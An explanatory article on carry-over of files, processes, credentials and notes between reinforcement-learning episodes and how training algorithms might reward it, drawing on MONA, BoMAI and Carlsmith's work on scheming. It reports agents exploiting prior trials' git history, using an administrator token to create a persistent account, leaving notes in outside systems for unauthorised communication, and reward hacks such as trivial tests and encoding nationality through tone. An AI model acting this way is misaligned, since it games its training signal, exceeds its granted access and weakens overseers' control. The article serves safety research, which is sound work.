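# Carry-over of state and resources within and across reinforcement-learning training episodes

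## Episodes, resets and what can outlast them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a learning algorithm changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers usually divide this experience into episodes, each one attempt at a task from a starting state to a scored end, and usually assume that every episode starts clean. This assumption can fail for agents that work on real computers, since a file, a background process or a password may survive one attempt and turn up in the next. These leftovers can make the score unreliable, because an agent may pass or fail due to what an earlier attempt left behind. They can also make it advantageous to gather resources, because what an agent stores in one episode may raise the rewards of later ones.

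### The basic vocabulary

The standard terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. For the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

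The agent aims to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. For an episode of n steps, the return from the start is G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. An action that earns nothing now can therefore be worth taking if it improves later rewards. The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. Returning to base to recharge earns zero, while searching for cans earns something, but if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. An agent that maximises return may therefore learn to recharge before the battery runs out. Preserving a resource in this way, within the period that the return covers, is intended behaviour.

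When an episode ends, a reset returns the environment to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a standard distribution. Under the textbook's condition, the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended", so the starting state of every episode comes from one fixed distribution, μ. If something survives the reset, the starting state of episode k + 1 depends partly on what happened in episodes 1 to k, and μ no longer describes it. The chapter also requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. A leftover file that a later agent can read is therefore part of the state, even if the task description doesn't mention it.

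### Training a language-model agent

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers connect it to software that runs some of that text as commands and returns the output to the model. During training, the commands run in a sandbox, which is either a container (a walled-off set of files and processes on a shared machine) or a virtual machine (a whole simulated computer).

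Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the training loop at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in three stages. During the rollout, an episode run to collect training data, the current model reads files, issues commands and observes the results. The training software then computes a reward from signals such as exit codes or the proportion of tests that pass. Finally, the learning algorithm uses the recorded attempts and their rewards to update the model's weights.

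Several attempts at one task usually run side by side, each in its own sandbox, as *TVCACHE* (2026) explains. Common algorithms subtract the group's average reward (the group baseline) from each attempt's reward and reinforce the attempts that score above the average. That comparison is fair only if all the attempts started from the same state. For this reason, *ME-VLM* (2026), a report on a model for robots and digital agents, starts all attempts at a task from equivalent snapshots and discards or resets each environment afterwards. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, gives every trial a fresh, isolated sandbox. Training systems normally aim for clean starts, but providing them takes a lot of work. A single production unit at DeepSeek serves about three million sandboxes a day.

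### Three spans of carry-over

Carry-over is any state or resource that survives from one action or episode into a later one, whether or not anyone intended it to.

An agent can't work through an episode unless state carries over between its actions. If it installs a library with one command, the library must still be there for the next. Huang and colleagues' sandboxes keep file edits, installed packages and started services for the whole session. Their containers have a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, and about one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe *Belayer*, a system that rescues interrupted episodes. They write the state after an action as P = (L, F, R), where L is the text the model has seen and produced, F is the file system and R is the running processes. Belayer restores all three together, because files from one moment and processes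 from another may not match each other or the text.

Designers may also join several tasks in a persistent workspace, a sandbox or folder deliberately kept from one task to the next. *SCLATE* (2026), a framework for training and testing agents over many sessions, saves an agent's state and memory and restores them in another container. One of its benchmarks covers 30 workdays and 346 rounds. In this setting, designers want the agent to benefit from notes it made on earlier days.

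The term "leak" applies only to unintended carry-over between episodes that the designers meant to be independent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a clear example, though from testing rather than training. The company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history (version-control software's record of every saved change) from previous trials.

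It is not always clear whether carry-over is intended. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents on cloud-hosted phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. Between episodes their system only returns the phone to its home screen, so files and clipboard contents may still be there for the next attempt. They regard this as useful practice for a messy world, but they also require periodic hard resets to keep accumulated state from making the tasks trivial. Because the designers knew about the carry-over and accepted it, it is not strictly a leak, but it can still distort the next attempt's score.

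### What does the carrying

Leftovers travel by several carriers, and deleting the sandbox removes only some of them.

| Carrier | Plain example | Does deleting the sandbox remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A half-finished repair in a project folder | Yes, unless the folder lies on the host machine |
| Running processes | A test server that still answers requests | Yes |
| Caches | A compiled copy of the program that the agent has to write | Only if the cache sits inside the sandbox |
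| Shared services | An upload to a package registry that many sandboxes use | No |
| Accounts and credentials | A new user account whose password still works | No |
| Written memory | A note that gives the date format the tests expect | It depends where the note lies |
| Changes to outside websites | A post on a social network | No |

Files and caches are the most ordinary things that can outlast a reset. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for turning existing programs into training tasks, deletes part of a program and asks the agent to write it again. Before training, a cleanup step removes compiled outputs, cached copies and files left behind by the agents that built the environment, since any of them might reveal the deleted code. The method then uses an agent to search the environment for anything the cleanup missed. Processes are sometimes deliberately left running to save start-up time. *CUA-Sandbox*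 (2026) shares running applications between environments and resets only each environment's private data, so the reset is clean only if all of that data has been correctly identified.

The carriers outside the sandbox are harder to clear. At OpenAI, each run had its own container, but the agents reached Artifactory, a package registry, through shared credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent trying to reach the internet during a training run in May 2026 incidentally wrote a file there. In June, during an evaluation, an agent used an administrator's token to create a persistent user account on the same service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the agents' unauthorised communication to a note or file that one agent left in an external system, usually as a form of memory. Beechey and colleagues point out that a local reset also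 cannot take back a social media post.

The model's weights also change between episodes, but this is learning rather than carry-over. Changing the weights is the purpose of training, and the change depends on the score, because the algorithm alters the weights according to how well the recorded attempts did. A leftover file can affect a later episode without any scoring. If the weights were frozen and one episode still affected the next, the cause would be carry-over. If the operators destroyed every sandbox and cleared every outside service, and the model behaved differently in the next episode because of a weight update, the cause would be learning.

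### One coding agent, two episodes

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding task passes through Amazon's training system. The example below follows two invented episodes along the same path. The repository holds a calendar program that misreads dates. Episode 1 is one attempt to fix this fault, and episode 2 is the next. By default, Amazon's system builds new sandboxes for each episode, so several of the kinds of carry-over described below can happen only if the operators reuse something or a cleanup fails.

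1. A worker program receives the task and requests a sandbox, which the system builds from an image, a stored template of files and software. Episode 2 starts from the same image. An agent cannot normally alter the template, but a used sandbox can become one if somebody saves it. DeepSeek does this deliberately when agents build new training environments, and Huang and colleagues remove residual data first so that reference answers do not end up in the template.

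2. The agent reads the code, edits the date function, installs a library, starts a test server in the background and writes itself a short note. If the operators recycle this sandbox, episode 2 may find any of these. Restoring the repository with git would undo the edit to the date function. As Zhou and colleagues observe, however, version control does not cover untracked files, installed packages and long-lived processes. The note, the library and the server could all still be there.

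3. The library came from a package registry that other sandboxes also use. Suppose the agent uploaded a file to it, made an account or posted a question on a public forum. Episode 2 can come across these even in a brand-new sandbox on another machine. Zhou and colleagues accordingly exclude writable remote services from what their recovery system guarantees to restore.

4. The agent stops, and the training software extracts a patch, the list of changed lines, and applies it in a separate grading sandbox where the tests run. The note and the server stay behind, which is a real protection. But the tests execute the agent's code, and that code can change the grading sandbox. If episode 2 is graded in the same one, its verdict may be wrong through no merit or fault of its own. Yan and colleagues, who allow at most eight reuses, tried this with leftovers that they had planted. In 787 gradings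 a plain reset gave 64 wrong outcomes, while checking the sandbox against a recorded baseline gave none. The test shows how easily a leftover can flip a verdict; it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces one.

5. The training software releases both sandboxes. If the request to delete one gets lost, that sandbox may run on through episode 2 with its test server still active, and any process in it that can write to a shared service can go on doing so. Nor does episode 2 always wait for episode 1 to finish. Amazon's system runs many episodes at once, so a note on a shared service could reach a neighbouring attempt while its writer is still at work.

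6. The reward goes to the learner, which updates the weights. This crossing is supposed to be open, but a leftover can exploit it indirectly. If the agent in episode 1 found an old answer and scored well, the update makes searching for old answers more likely, and the habit reaches later episodes even after somebody has deleted the answer itself.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured how strong that last effect can be. Its training containers included a full git history containing the correct repair, left there by the environment's builders rather than by an earlier episode. In a run without countermeasures, the share of attempts that used git to look past the current version rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200, and mean reward was 0.30 higher for attempts that did so. Those agents gained reward within their own episodes. Whether training can also reward an agent for leaving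 something useful to a later episode depends on how the algorithm assigns credit for rewards that arrive after the agent's episode ends.

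## The assumption that training rewards only gains within the episode

The usual assumption is that training cannot reward an agent for what it leaves to a later episode. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to raise the average return, J(π) = E[G], and an episode's return G includes no reward from any other episode.

Suppose a coding agent can write a note that would help with the next attempt at the same task. Writing the note takes time, which lowers the agent's own reward by 0.05, but a later agent that found it would score 0.30 higher. If the reset deletes the note, no later agent gets the extra 0.30, and the episode in which the note was written still scores 0.05 less. Over many updates, the algorithm should therefore make note-writing rarer.

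Even if the note survives, training may not reward writing it. The later agent then scores 0.30 higher, but an algorithm that credits each action only with rewards from its own episode cannot credit the writing of the note with any of that gain. The environment's reset and the algorithm's limit on credit are therefore separate barriers to rewarding carry-over, and either would be enough if it worked perfectly. They fail for different reasons, and a broken reset does not by itself mean that training rewards carry-over.

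### Why the assumption is attractive

Much of machine learning relies on a similar simplification. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that algorithms commonly treat their future data as unaffected by their own outputs. But a news recommender's choices, for example, can change what its readers like and which readers stay.

The assumption is nearly true when a language model first learns to predict human-written text, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind, but adds that this is less true once models learn from text that language models wrote. Reinforcement-learning agents produce their own training data by acting, so whether the assumption holds for them depends on the reset between episodes and the limit on credit.

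The assumption appeals to safety researchers because a short horizon makes power less useful. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power, since power makes most goals easier to reach. But an agent whose rewards all arrive within twenty minutes has little use for a server account that becomes valuable next week. If training rewards only gains made within the episode, it gives the agent no incentive to stockpile anything for afterwards.

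### Where the episode really ends

How reassuring this assumption is depends on how long the episode lasts, and "episode" has two meanings that can refer to different periods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes them in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce models that perform well in order to gain power later.

The intuitive episode is "a natural-seeming temporal unit that you give reward at the end of", such as a game of chess, a conversation with a chatbot, or an attempt at a coding task. The unit is an episode because the designers chose to call it one.

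For a model that acts at time t₁, the incentivized episode is the period after t₁ that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". The training process determines its length, because a consequence falls within the episode only if weight updates respond to it. The model could ignore everything that happens later without any update pushing it to stop. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update responds to anything after July 1. It may be far shorter, and the designers have to investigate to find out how long it is.

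By definition, training directly rewards only gains within the incentivized episode. The substantive assumption is that the incentivized episode is no longer than the intuitive one. In a section of the report that also appeared separately as *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith explains why people conflate the two: the reward comes at the end of the intuitive episode, the environment resets there, and the model has no obvious way to affect the next one. Carry-over undermines the last two reasons.

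Language models provide an example that involves no sandbox. During pretraining, a model predicts a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a designer might call each prediction an episode. But the network reuses its earlier calculations when it predicts later tokens, and the training signal flows back through those connections. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training therefore shapes the work done at one token partly for the benefit of later ones, and that a model with limited capacity will give up some accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better. Its author and colleagues also trained four models with this backward flow blocked and four ordinary ones, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. The blocked models did slightly worse at the smallest size and fell further behind as size increased. These experiments were informal and have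 no published figures, so they are weak evidence of how much enforcing a short horizon reduces accuracy. They do illustrate that the horizon depends on the path of the training signal, not on what the designer calls an episode.

For reinforcement learning, Carlsmith relies on Krueger and colleagues, who found that simple learners did not give up immediate reward for later reward when they had the chance, but some other supposedly short-sighted methods did. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that a short incentivized episode is achievable, and may well be the default, but that nobody should assume it without examining the algorithm in detail and preferably running experiments. In a footnote, Carlsmith admits to being "still a bit confused" about whether unexpectedly good starting positions could reinforce the policies that led to them. Carlsmith also warns that the section's terms could give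 readers "inappropriate comfort" about how far ahead training directly encourages a model to look.

### A boxed agent that cares about one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) bases a safety argument on a firm boundary. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a mathematical construction that no real computer could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of rival theories. The construction is still useful because it makes each assumption explicit.

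The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps count as zero reward. In each episode, the agent chooses its actions only to maximise the expected sum of that episode's rewards. It therefore gains nothing by influencing the outside world, because the operator can carry out a plan there on its behalf only after the episode's rewards have all been given.

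This argument does not require a clean reset between episodes. The operator reads the agent's output, leaves the room, and acts on it, so the agent may have changed the world by the time the operator returns. Cohen and colleagues explicitly allow the room's state in episode i + 1 to depend on the outside world, which depends on what happened in episode i. This carry-over is harmless only because the agent does not consider rewards beyond the current episode.

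A harder problem is that two models of the reward may fit the agent's experience equally well. The reward could be whatever the operator gives, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent has no evidence to tell these apart. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later rewrote it. The agent would then be acting on the outside world to change a reward that should already have been final. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring causal diagram does not establish that an agent in that situation will behave well.

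Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to favour theories that need little memory to model events during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells for this gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A theory in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that also tracks events outside. They assume that this difference holds for all sufficiently accurate harmful theories, and call it the Space Requirements Assumption. They use the assumption to prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1. They also prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches that of a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

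Cohen and colleagues' proof is about the long run, and they offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before that. They also have little evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption. They found that the better reinforcement-learning programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which at most suggests that the assumption can be tested.

The argument fails if the room isn't sealed during an episode, because the agent could then use power gained outside to raise rewards that are still to come. Today's coding agents don't work in such a room. OpenAI's agents, for example, could write to a shared package registry while their own episodes were still running. The argument also fails if the agent's objective includes rewards from the next episode, even slightly. The design lets the agent affect the outside world through the operator, so an agent that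 stood to gain from later rewards would have an incentive to get the operator to act for it outside the room.

### MONA and the single step

BoMAI's horizon is written into an explicit calculation, but a neural network has no line of code that sets its horizon, so designers who want a short one have to create it through the training signal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind do this in *MONA*, cutting the horizon from an episode to a single step.

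Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through a strategy that its designers would not want, and at least two of the steps are useless without each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations because it credits each action with what follows. In state sᵢ it favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) drops everything after the first term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

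rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result about incentives. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. Under ordinary training, such paths reach every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, they stop at the state that the action immediately produces and the two rewards attached to it. This removes the incentive to set something up now for a later reward, but an incentive to mislead the overseer remains because approval is one of the two rewards.

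MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests graded. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and ordinary training taught the model to indicate it through the summary's tone. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

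The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the released data for a neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

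These experiments are good evidence that shortening the span of credit changes what agents learn. They are less direct evidence about what carries over between episodes, because the language-model episodes had only two steps and none of the experiments left anything behind for a later episode. Still, the finding extends naturally to that case, since an action that gets no credit for the next step should get none for the next episode either.

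Like BoMAI, MONA does not rely on clean resets. State passes freely from step to step, and an agent may leave things behind, but the approval must not depend on how those things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in the loan task by having a frozen copy of a model finish each episode and using its result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and the decisions again depended on nationality. In a persistent workspace, it would be easy to break the rule by accident. An overseer who waits until the next day to see whether an agent's files proved useful, and then scores the agent accordingly, has put the outcome back into the training signal.

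Leftover state can also weaken MONA without any error in the approval. MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected test cases and returns the listed answers. If one episode's trivial tests stayed in the folder and graded the next episode's code, the later agent could collect the reward without setting anything up. A hack that takes two steps in a clean environment would then take only one, and MONA would not prevent it. None of the experiments tested this, but it follows from the method's definition, so a team using MONA still has good reason to reset properly.

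The short horizon also keeps an agent trained with MONA from discovering good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They describe a compromise in which credit extends over M steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon improved performance when the approval was poor, but it also made the hack more likely. Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one is also hard. In Heath's best run with a learned, calibrated approval model, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that had barely learned the task had little chance to learn the hack, so the runs don't settle whether learned approval is safe.

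### Short-sighted training and far-sighted models

Even if training perfectly limits credit to gains within the episode, the resulting model may have goals that extend beyond it. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible for all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, and training might settle on the longer-term one because it is simpler to represent. As a loose parallel, evolution has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects.

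Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, and that a model may still pursue hacks because of a character it picked up elsewhere in its training. They also show that a shorter horizon does not always reduce long-term success. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to find the best path and scores 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

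The reply is that removing direct pressure towards later gains still helps a good deal. If updates respond only to what happens within ten minutes, training does not penalise a model for ignoring everything afterwards, nor does it make the model any better at arranging later gains. A far-sighted strategy then has to arise by chance or come from some other source. Farquhar and colleagues consider a hack found by accident much less dangerous than one found by optimisation, and they think short-sighted agents are highly unlikely to stumble on long, deceptive hacks.

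A commenter on Carlsmith's section called the concept of the incentivized episode confused and disputed the conclusions drawn from it about goals that reach past the episode. The definition identifies which events produce the reward, but it does not settle what they reward. Designers could give a high score, within the episode, to any behaviour that suggests concern for the distant future. Every update would then respond only to events within the episode, but training would still teach the model to look beyond it. Carlsmith comes close to conceding this. He describes a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to maximise long-term profit, and grants that it is natural to say such training pushes the model directly towards the longer-term goal.

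The objection seems right, but it only limits how far the reply applies. A firm boundary prevents training from rewarding a leftover for the reward it later brought. Training can still reward habits that also help in later episodes, such as keeping tidy notes or holding on to a working password, if those habits increase reward before the current episode ends. More of these habits will do so in longer episodes, and Carlsmith expects longer episodes to make beyond-episode goals more likely.

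## How a learning algorithm could credit gains that arrive after the episode

Suppose that building a cache lowers a coding agent's reward by 0.1 in the current episode and raises the expected reward of the next episode from 0.5 to 0.8. Whether training makes cache-building more common depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into weight updates. Under the simplest algorithm, later agents learn to use a surviving cache, but no agent has an incentive to build one. Real training systems can break the conditions this result depends on, sometimes by accident.

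### The update from a single episode

Language-model agents mostly learn by policy-gradient methods, which use sampled episodes to estimate how a small change in the weights would change the average return. For one episode, the basic estimate is

g = Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, oₜ is everything it has observed by then, and Gₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The update therefore strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it, and the formula includes no reward from other episodes.

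Now let the starting state depend on earlier episodes. Some of the return may come from inherited state and be the same whatever the agent does, as when a cache automatically speeds up every test run. Call that part B. Its average contribution to the update at any step is

Σₐ π(a | o) · B · ∇ log π(a | o) = B · ∇ Σₐ π(a | o) = B · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the possible actions always add up to 1. Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, prove a general version of this for systems in which outside events, such as jobs arriving at a server, affect the reward. Their proof requires those events to be independent of the agent's action, given what the agent has observed. An inherited bonus of this kind meets the same condition, since nothing the agent does now can change what happened before the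 episode began. It makes no difference that an earlier version of the same policy built the cache.

For example, suppose a policy builds a cache in 90% of episodes, and a single weight w sets the log-odds of building, so raising w makes building more common. In an episode where the agent builds, an inherited bonus of 0.3 raises w by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. In an episode where it doesn't build, the same bonus lowers w by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Building happens nine times as often, so the two effects cancel on average. The reward lost by building doesn't cancel, and it lowers w by 0.009 on average.

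Training does not necessarily reinforce behavior that increases total reward across episodes, though Carlsmith discusses the intuition that it must. Suppose an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Giving produces much more reward in total, but the 10 units arrive in the next day's episode, where they reinforce whatever that day's agent does, whether it gives or takes.

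An algorithm that really maximised reward over the whole run would need another term. Let μ(s) be the long-run share of episodes that start in state s under the current policy, and V(s) the expected return from that state. The long-run average return is Σₛ μ(s)V(s), and its gradient is

Σₛ μ(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇μ(s).

The ordinary update estimates the sum containing ∇V but leaves out the sum containing ∇μ, which measures how a change in the policy alters the states that later episodes inherit. For the agent that builds 90% of the time, the ∇V sum is −0.009 and the ∇μ sum is +0.027. Building more often would therefore raise long-run reward, but training makes the agent build less often.

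Leftovers can still slow learning by adding noise. Mao and colleagues trained an agent to send incoming jobs to one of two servers, where a burst of large jobs could make a good choice look bad. Compared with a standard baseline, subtracting one that accounted for the actual sequence of jobs cut the variance of the gradient estimate about fiftyfold and gave 33% higher test reward. Attempts that inherit different leftovers pose a similar problem, because some score well through luck.

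### Finding and using what others left

The cancellation applies only to a bonus that the agent gets whatever it does. If the agent has to open a folder to benefit from the cache, the benefit depends on its action and therefore affects the update. Suppose looking in the folder lowers the current reward by 0.02, and finding a usable cache, which happens with probability q, raises it by 0.3. Looking then raises the reward on average, by 0.3q − 0.02, if q is above about 7%. Above that threshold, training will make looking more common even if most searches find nothing. The *Arctic-SWE* agents that learned to search the git history fit this pattern.

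If caches persist across episodes but agents get credit only for rewards within the current episode, agents should therefore learn to search for caches but not to build them. If the agents are the only source of caches, the supply runs out as training proceeds, and searching eventually stops increasing reward too. The supply can last if designers leave useful material behind, or if agents produce it as a by-product of something that helps them immediately.

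### When building pays the builder

That by-product case can arise under an ordinary algorithm. Suppose the cache also saves the builder 0.15 of reward later in its own episode. Building now earns a net 0.05, so training makes it more common, and the next agent gains 0.3 even though the builder gets no credit for that gain. Agents at OpenAI left notes in outside systems as a form of memory, and training could have reinforced that behavior in the same way.

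This kind of credit rewards an agent only for benefits it receives itself. An agent trained this way has no reason to spend extra effort making the cache last beyond the episode, and should be indifferent between a temporary folder and a permanent one if both are equally convenient. If it did spend extra effort on durability it could not use within the episode, that would be evidence that something else was rewarding it, or that the habit had carried over from a setting where durability was rewarded.

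### When the return runs past the boundary

Designers can also count several episodes in one return. If the return covers two episodes and the agent builds in the earlier one, the credit for building is −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2, compared with −0.1 for a single-episode return. If the algorithm discounts the later episode's reward by a factor γ, the credit is −0.1 + 0.3γ, which is positive when γ is greater than one third. A designer might use a multi-episode return to teach an agent to look after a workspace across a series of tasks.

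An algorithm can also credit later gains by mistake. Training software often stores many episodes end to end in one buffer and computes credit by working backwards through it. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of programs that do this calculation on graphics processors, includes the rule that credit "must not propagate across episode boundaries". If a boundary marker is missing, the calculation adds rewards from one stored episode to the episode before it. That would credit the cache only if the two episodes also followed each other in the same workspace; otherwise, the added rewards would be unrelated.

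Algorithms can also credit later gains, less obviously, through how they handle time limits. Many algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. When an episode ends naturally, the value of whatever comes next is zero. When a time limit cuts off a task that could have continued, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding the estimated value of the last state, so that the agent does not learn to act as if the world ended there. This suits a robot that should keep its balance indefinitely, but if the value function rates a state with a cache 0.3 higher than one without, an agent that builds a cache just before the cut-off gets −0.1 + 0.3γ of credit.

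A perfect reset does not prevent this. The estimate is for a continuation that never happens, so the agent gets the credit even if the operators delete the sandbox a second later. The procedure never connects the cut-off state to the first state of the next episode, and it encourages preparation for a later period without any actual carry-over, as long as the value function has learned from earlier points in other episodes to assign higher values to states with useful caches.

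### When something selects among policies

Training often involves a slower selection process on top of the weight updates. Engineers may run several learners and keep the best, or save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during a run and release the highest-scoring one. Krueger and colleagues call the weight updates the inner loop and the selection process the outer loop.

An outer loop that compares policies by score can favour building even while every inner-loop update discourages it. For example, suppose two policies each have their own lasting workspace. One always builds, so each of its episodes inherits a cache and scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The other never builds and scores 0.5, so the outer loop will rank the builder higher by 0.2. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the designers then keep whichever does best in the last game. If an agent can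 sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one, this selection favours doing so.

The effect persists even when the outer loop selects policies using the result of a single episode. A policy that usually builds a cache has usually inherited one from its own previous episode, so it still scores 0.7. Krueger and colleagues propose that this correlation explains why population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, favoured cooperation with later episodes even when it selected after every step.

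These mechanisms work only if policies encounter the state or resources they left behind, and only if what they left affects the scores used for selection. If a developer tests each checkpoint in a fresh sandbox, a policy that builds up resources for later episodes gains no advantage. Context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues, works on the same principle. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so the resources each learner leaves behind go to a competitor.

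Carlsmith also expects some outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the inner loop's weight updates. Picking one of eight checkpoints provides at most three bits of information, whereas the inner loop draws on thousands of scored attempts. But a single selection can be decisive if the inner loop barely discourages building, for instance because building reduces reward by 0.001 instead of 0.1.

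### When estimates mix up luck and action

An algorithm may also credit the act of building a cache because it misattributes past rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner cannot see whether a cache exists, counts only immediate reward, and averages over all its experience. Suppose also that it built 90% of the time in one half of its history and 10% of the time in the other.

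The agent did most of its building in the period when it had also been building in the preceding episodes, so 82% of the episodes in which it built had inherited a cache, compared with 18% of those in which it did not. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.646 for building and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.554 for not building. Building looks better by 0.092, although it lowers the current reward by 0.1 every time. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Krueger and colleagues saw a related failure in some Q-learning runs, under specially chosen starting conditions.

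The basic policy-gradient update avoids the error because it compares actions drawn from the same policy, which are all equally likely to inherit a cache. Adding a learned value function is safe if the algorithm only subtracts it as a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, even if it is inaccurate. The error occurs when an algorithm uses a contaminated value estimate in place of reward or to choose actions.

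Discarding data can bring the problem back. Suppose half the attempts inherit a cache, and those that build without inheriting one run out of time. If the training software drops the timed-out attempts, the remaining builders all had a cache and average 0.7, while attempts that did not build average 0.65, so building once again looks better than it is. Scoring the timed-out attempts as zero would correct this, since builders would then average 0.35.

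*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on DeepSeek's current family of models, describes a similar distortion. Restarting interrupted responses from scratch would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek's software therefore records each token as the model generates it and resumes from the point of interruption. The report applies this reasoning to length, but the same reasoning holds for anything that affects which attempts survive.

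### Eight attempts in one workspace

The examples so far involve episodes that follow one another. A group baseline also links attempts that run side by side. The most common method that uses one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DAPO* (2025) gives its formula for the advantage, the number that replaces the raw reward in the update:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

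Some methods omit the division, and the effect of sharing a workspace is easiest to see without it. Suppose eight attempts run at the same time in one workspace, and one of them builds a cache early enough for the other seven to benefit. The builder's expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and that of each other attempt is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The group mean is (0.4 + 7 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.75, so the builder's advantage is −0.35 and each of the others gets +0.05.

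If the attempts had run in separate workspaces, the builder would have scored 0.4 and the others 0.5, giving the builder an advantage of −0.0875. Sharing makes the penalty four times as large. In a group of n attempts, if building the cache lowers the builder's score by c and raises each of the others' scores by h, the builder's advantage is −(1 − 1/n)(c + h). Training therefore discourages building the cache more strongly when the cache helps the other attempts more.

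This happens because building raises the baseline that the algorithm compares the builder against. A baseline is harmless only if it does not depend on the action, and a shared workspace violates that condition. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which models a sandbox agent's work as a sequence of states and actions, describes GRPO's attempts as independent runs from the same starting state. Eight agents that can change one another's files are not independent, even if they start together from the same snapshot.

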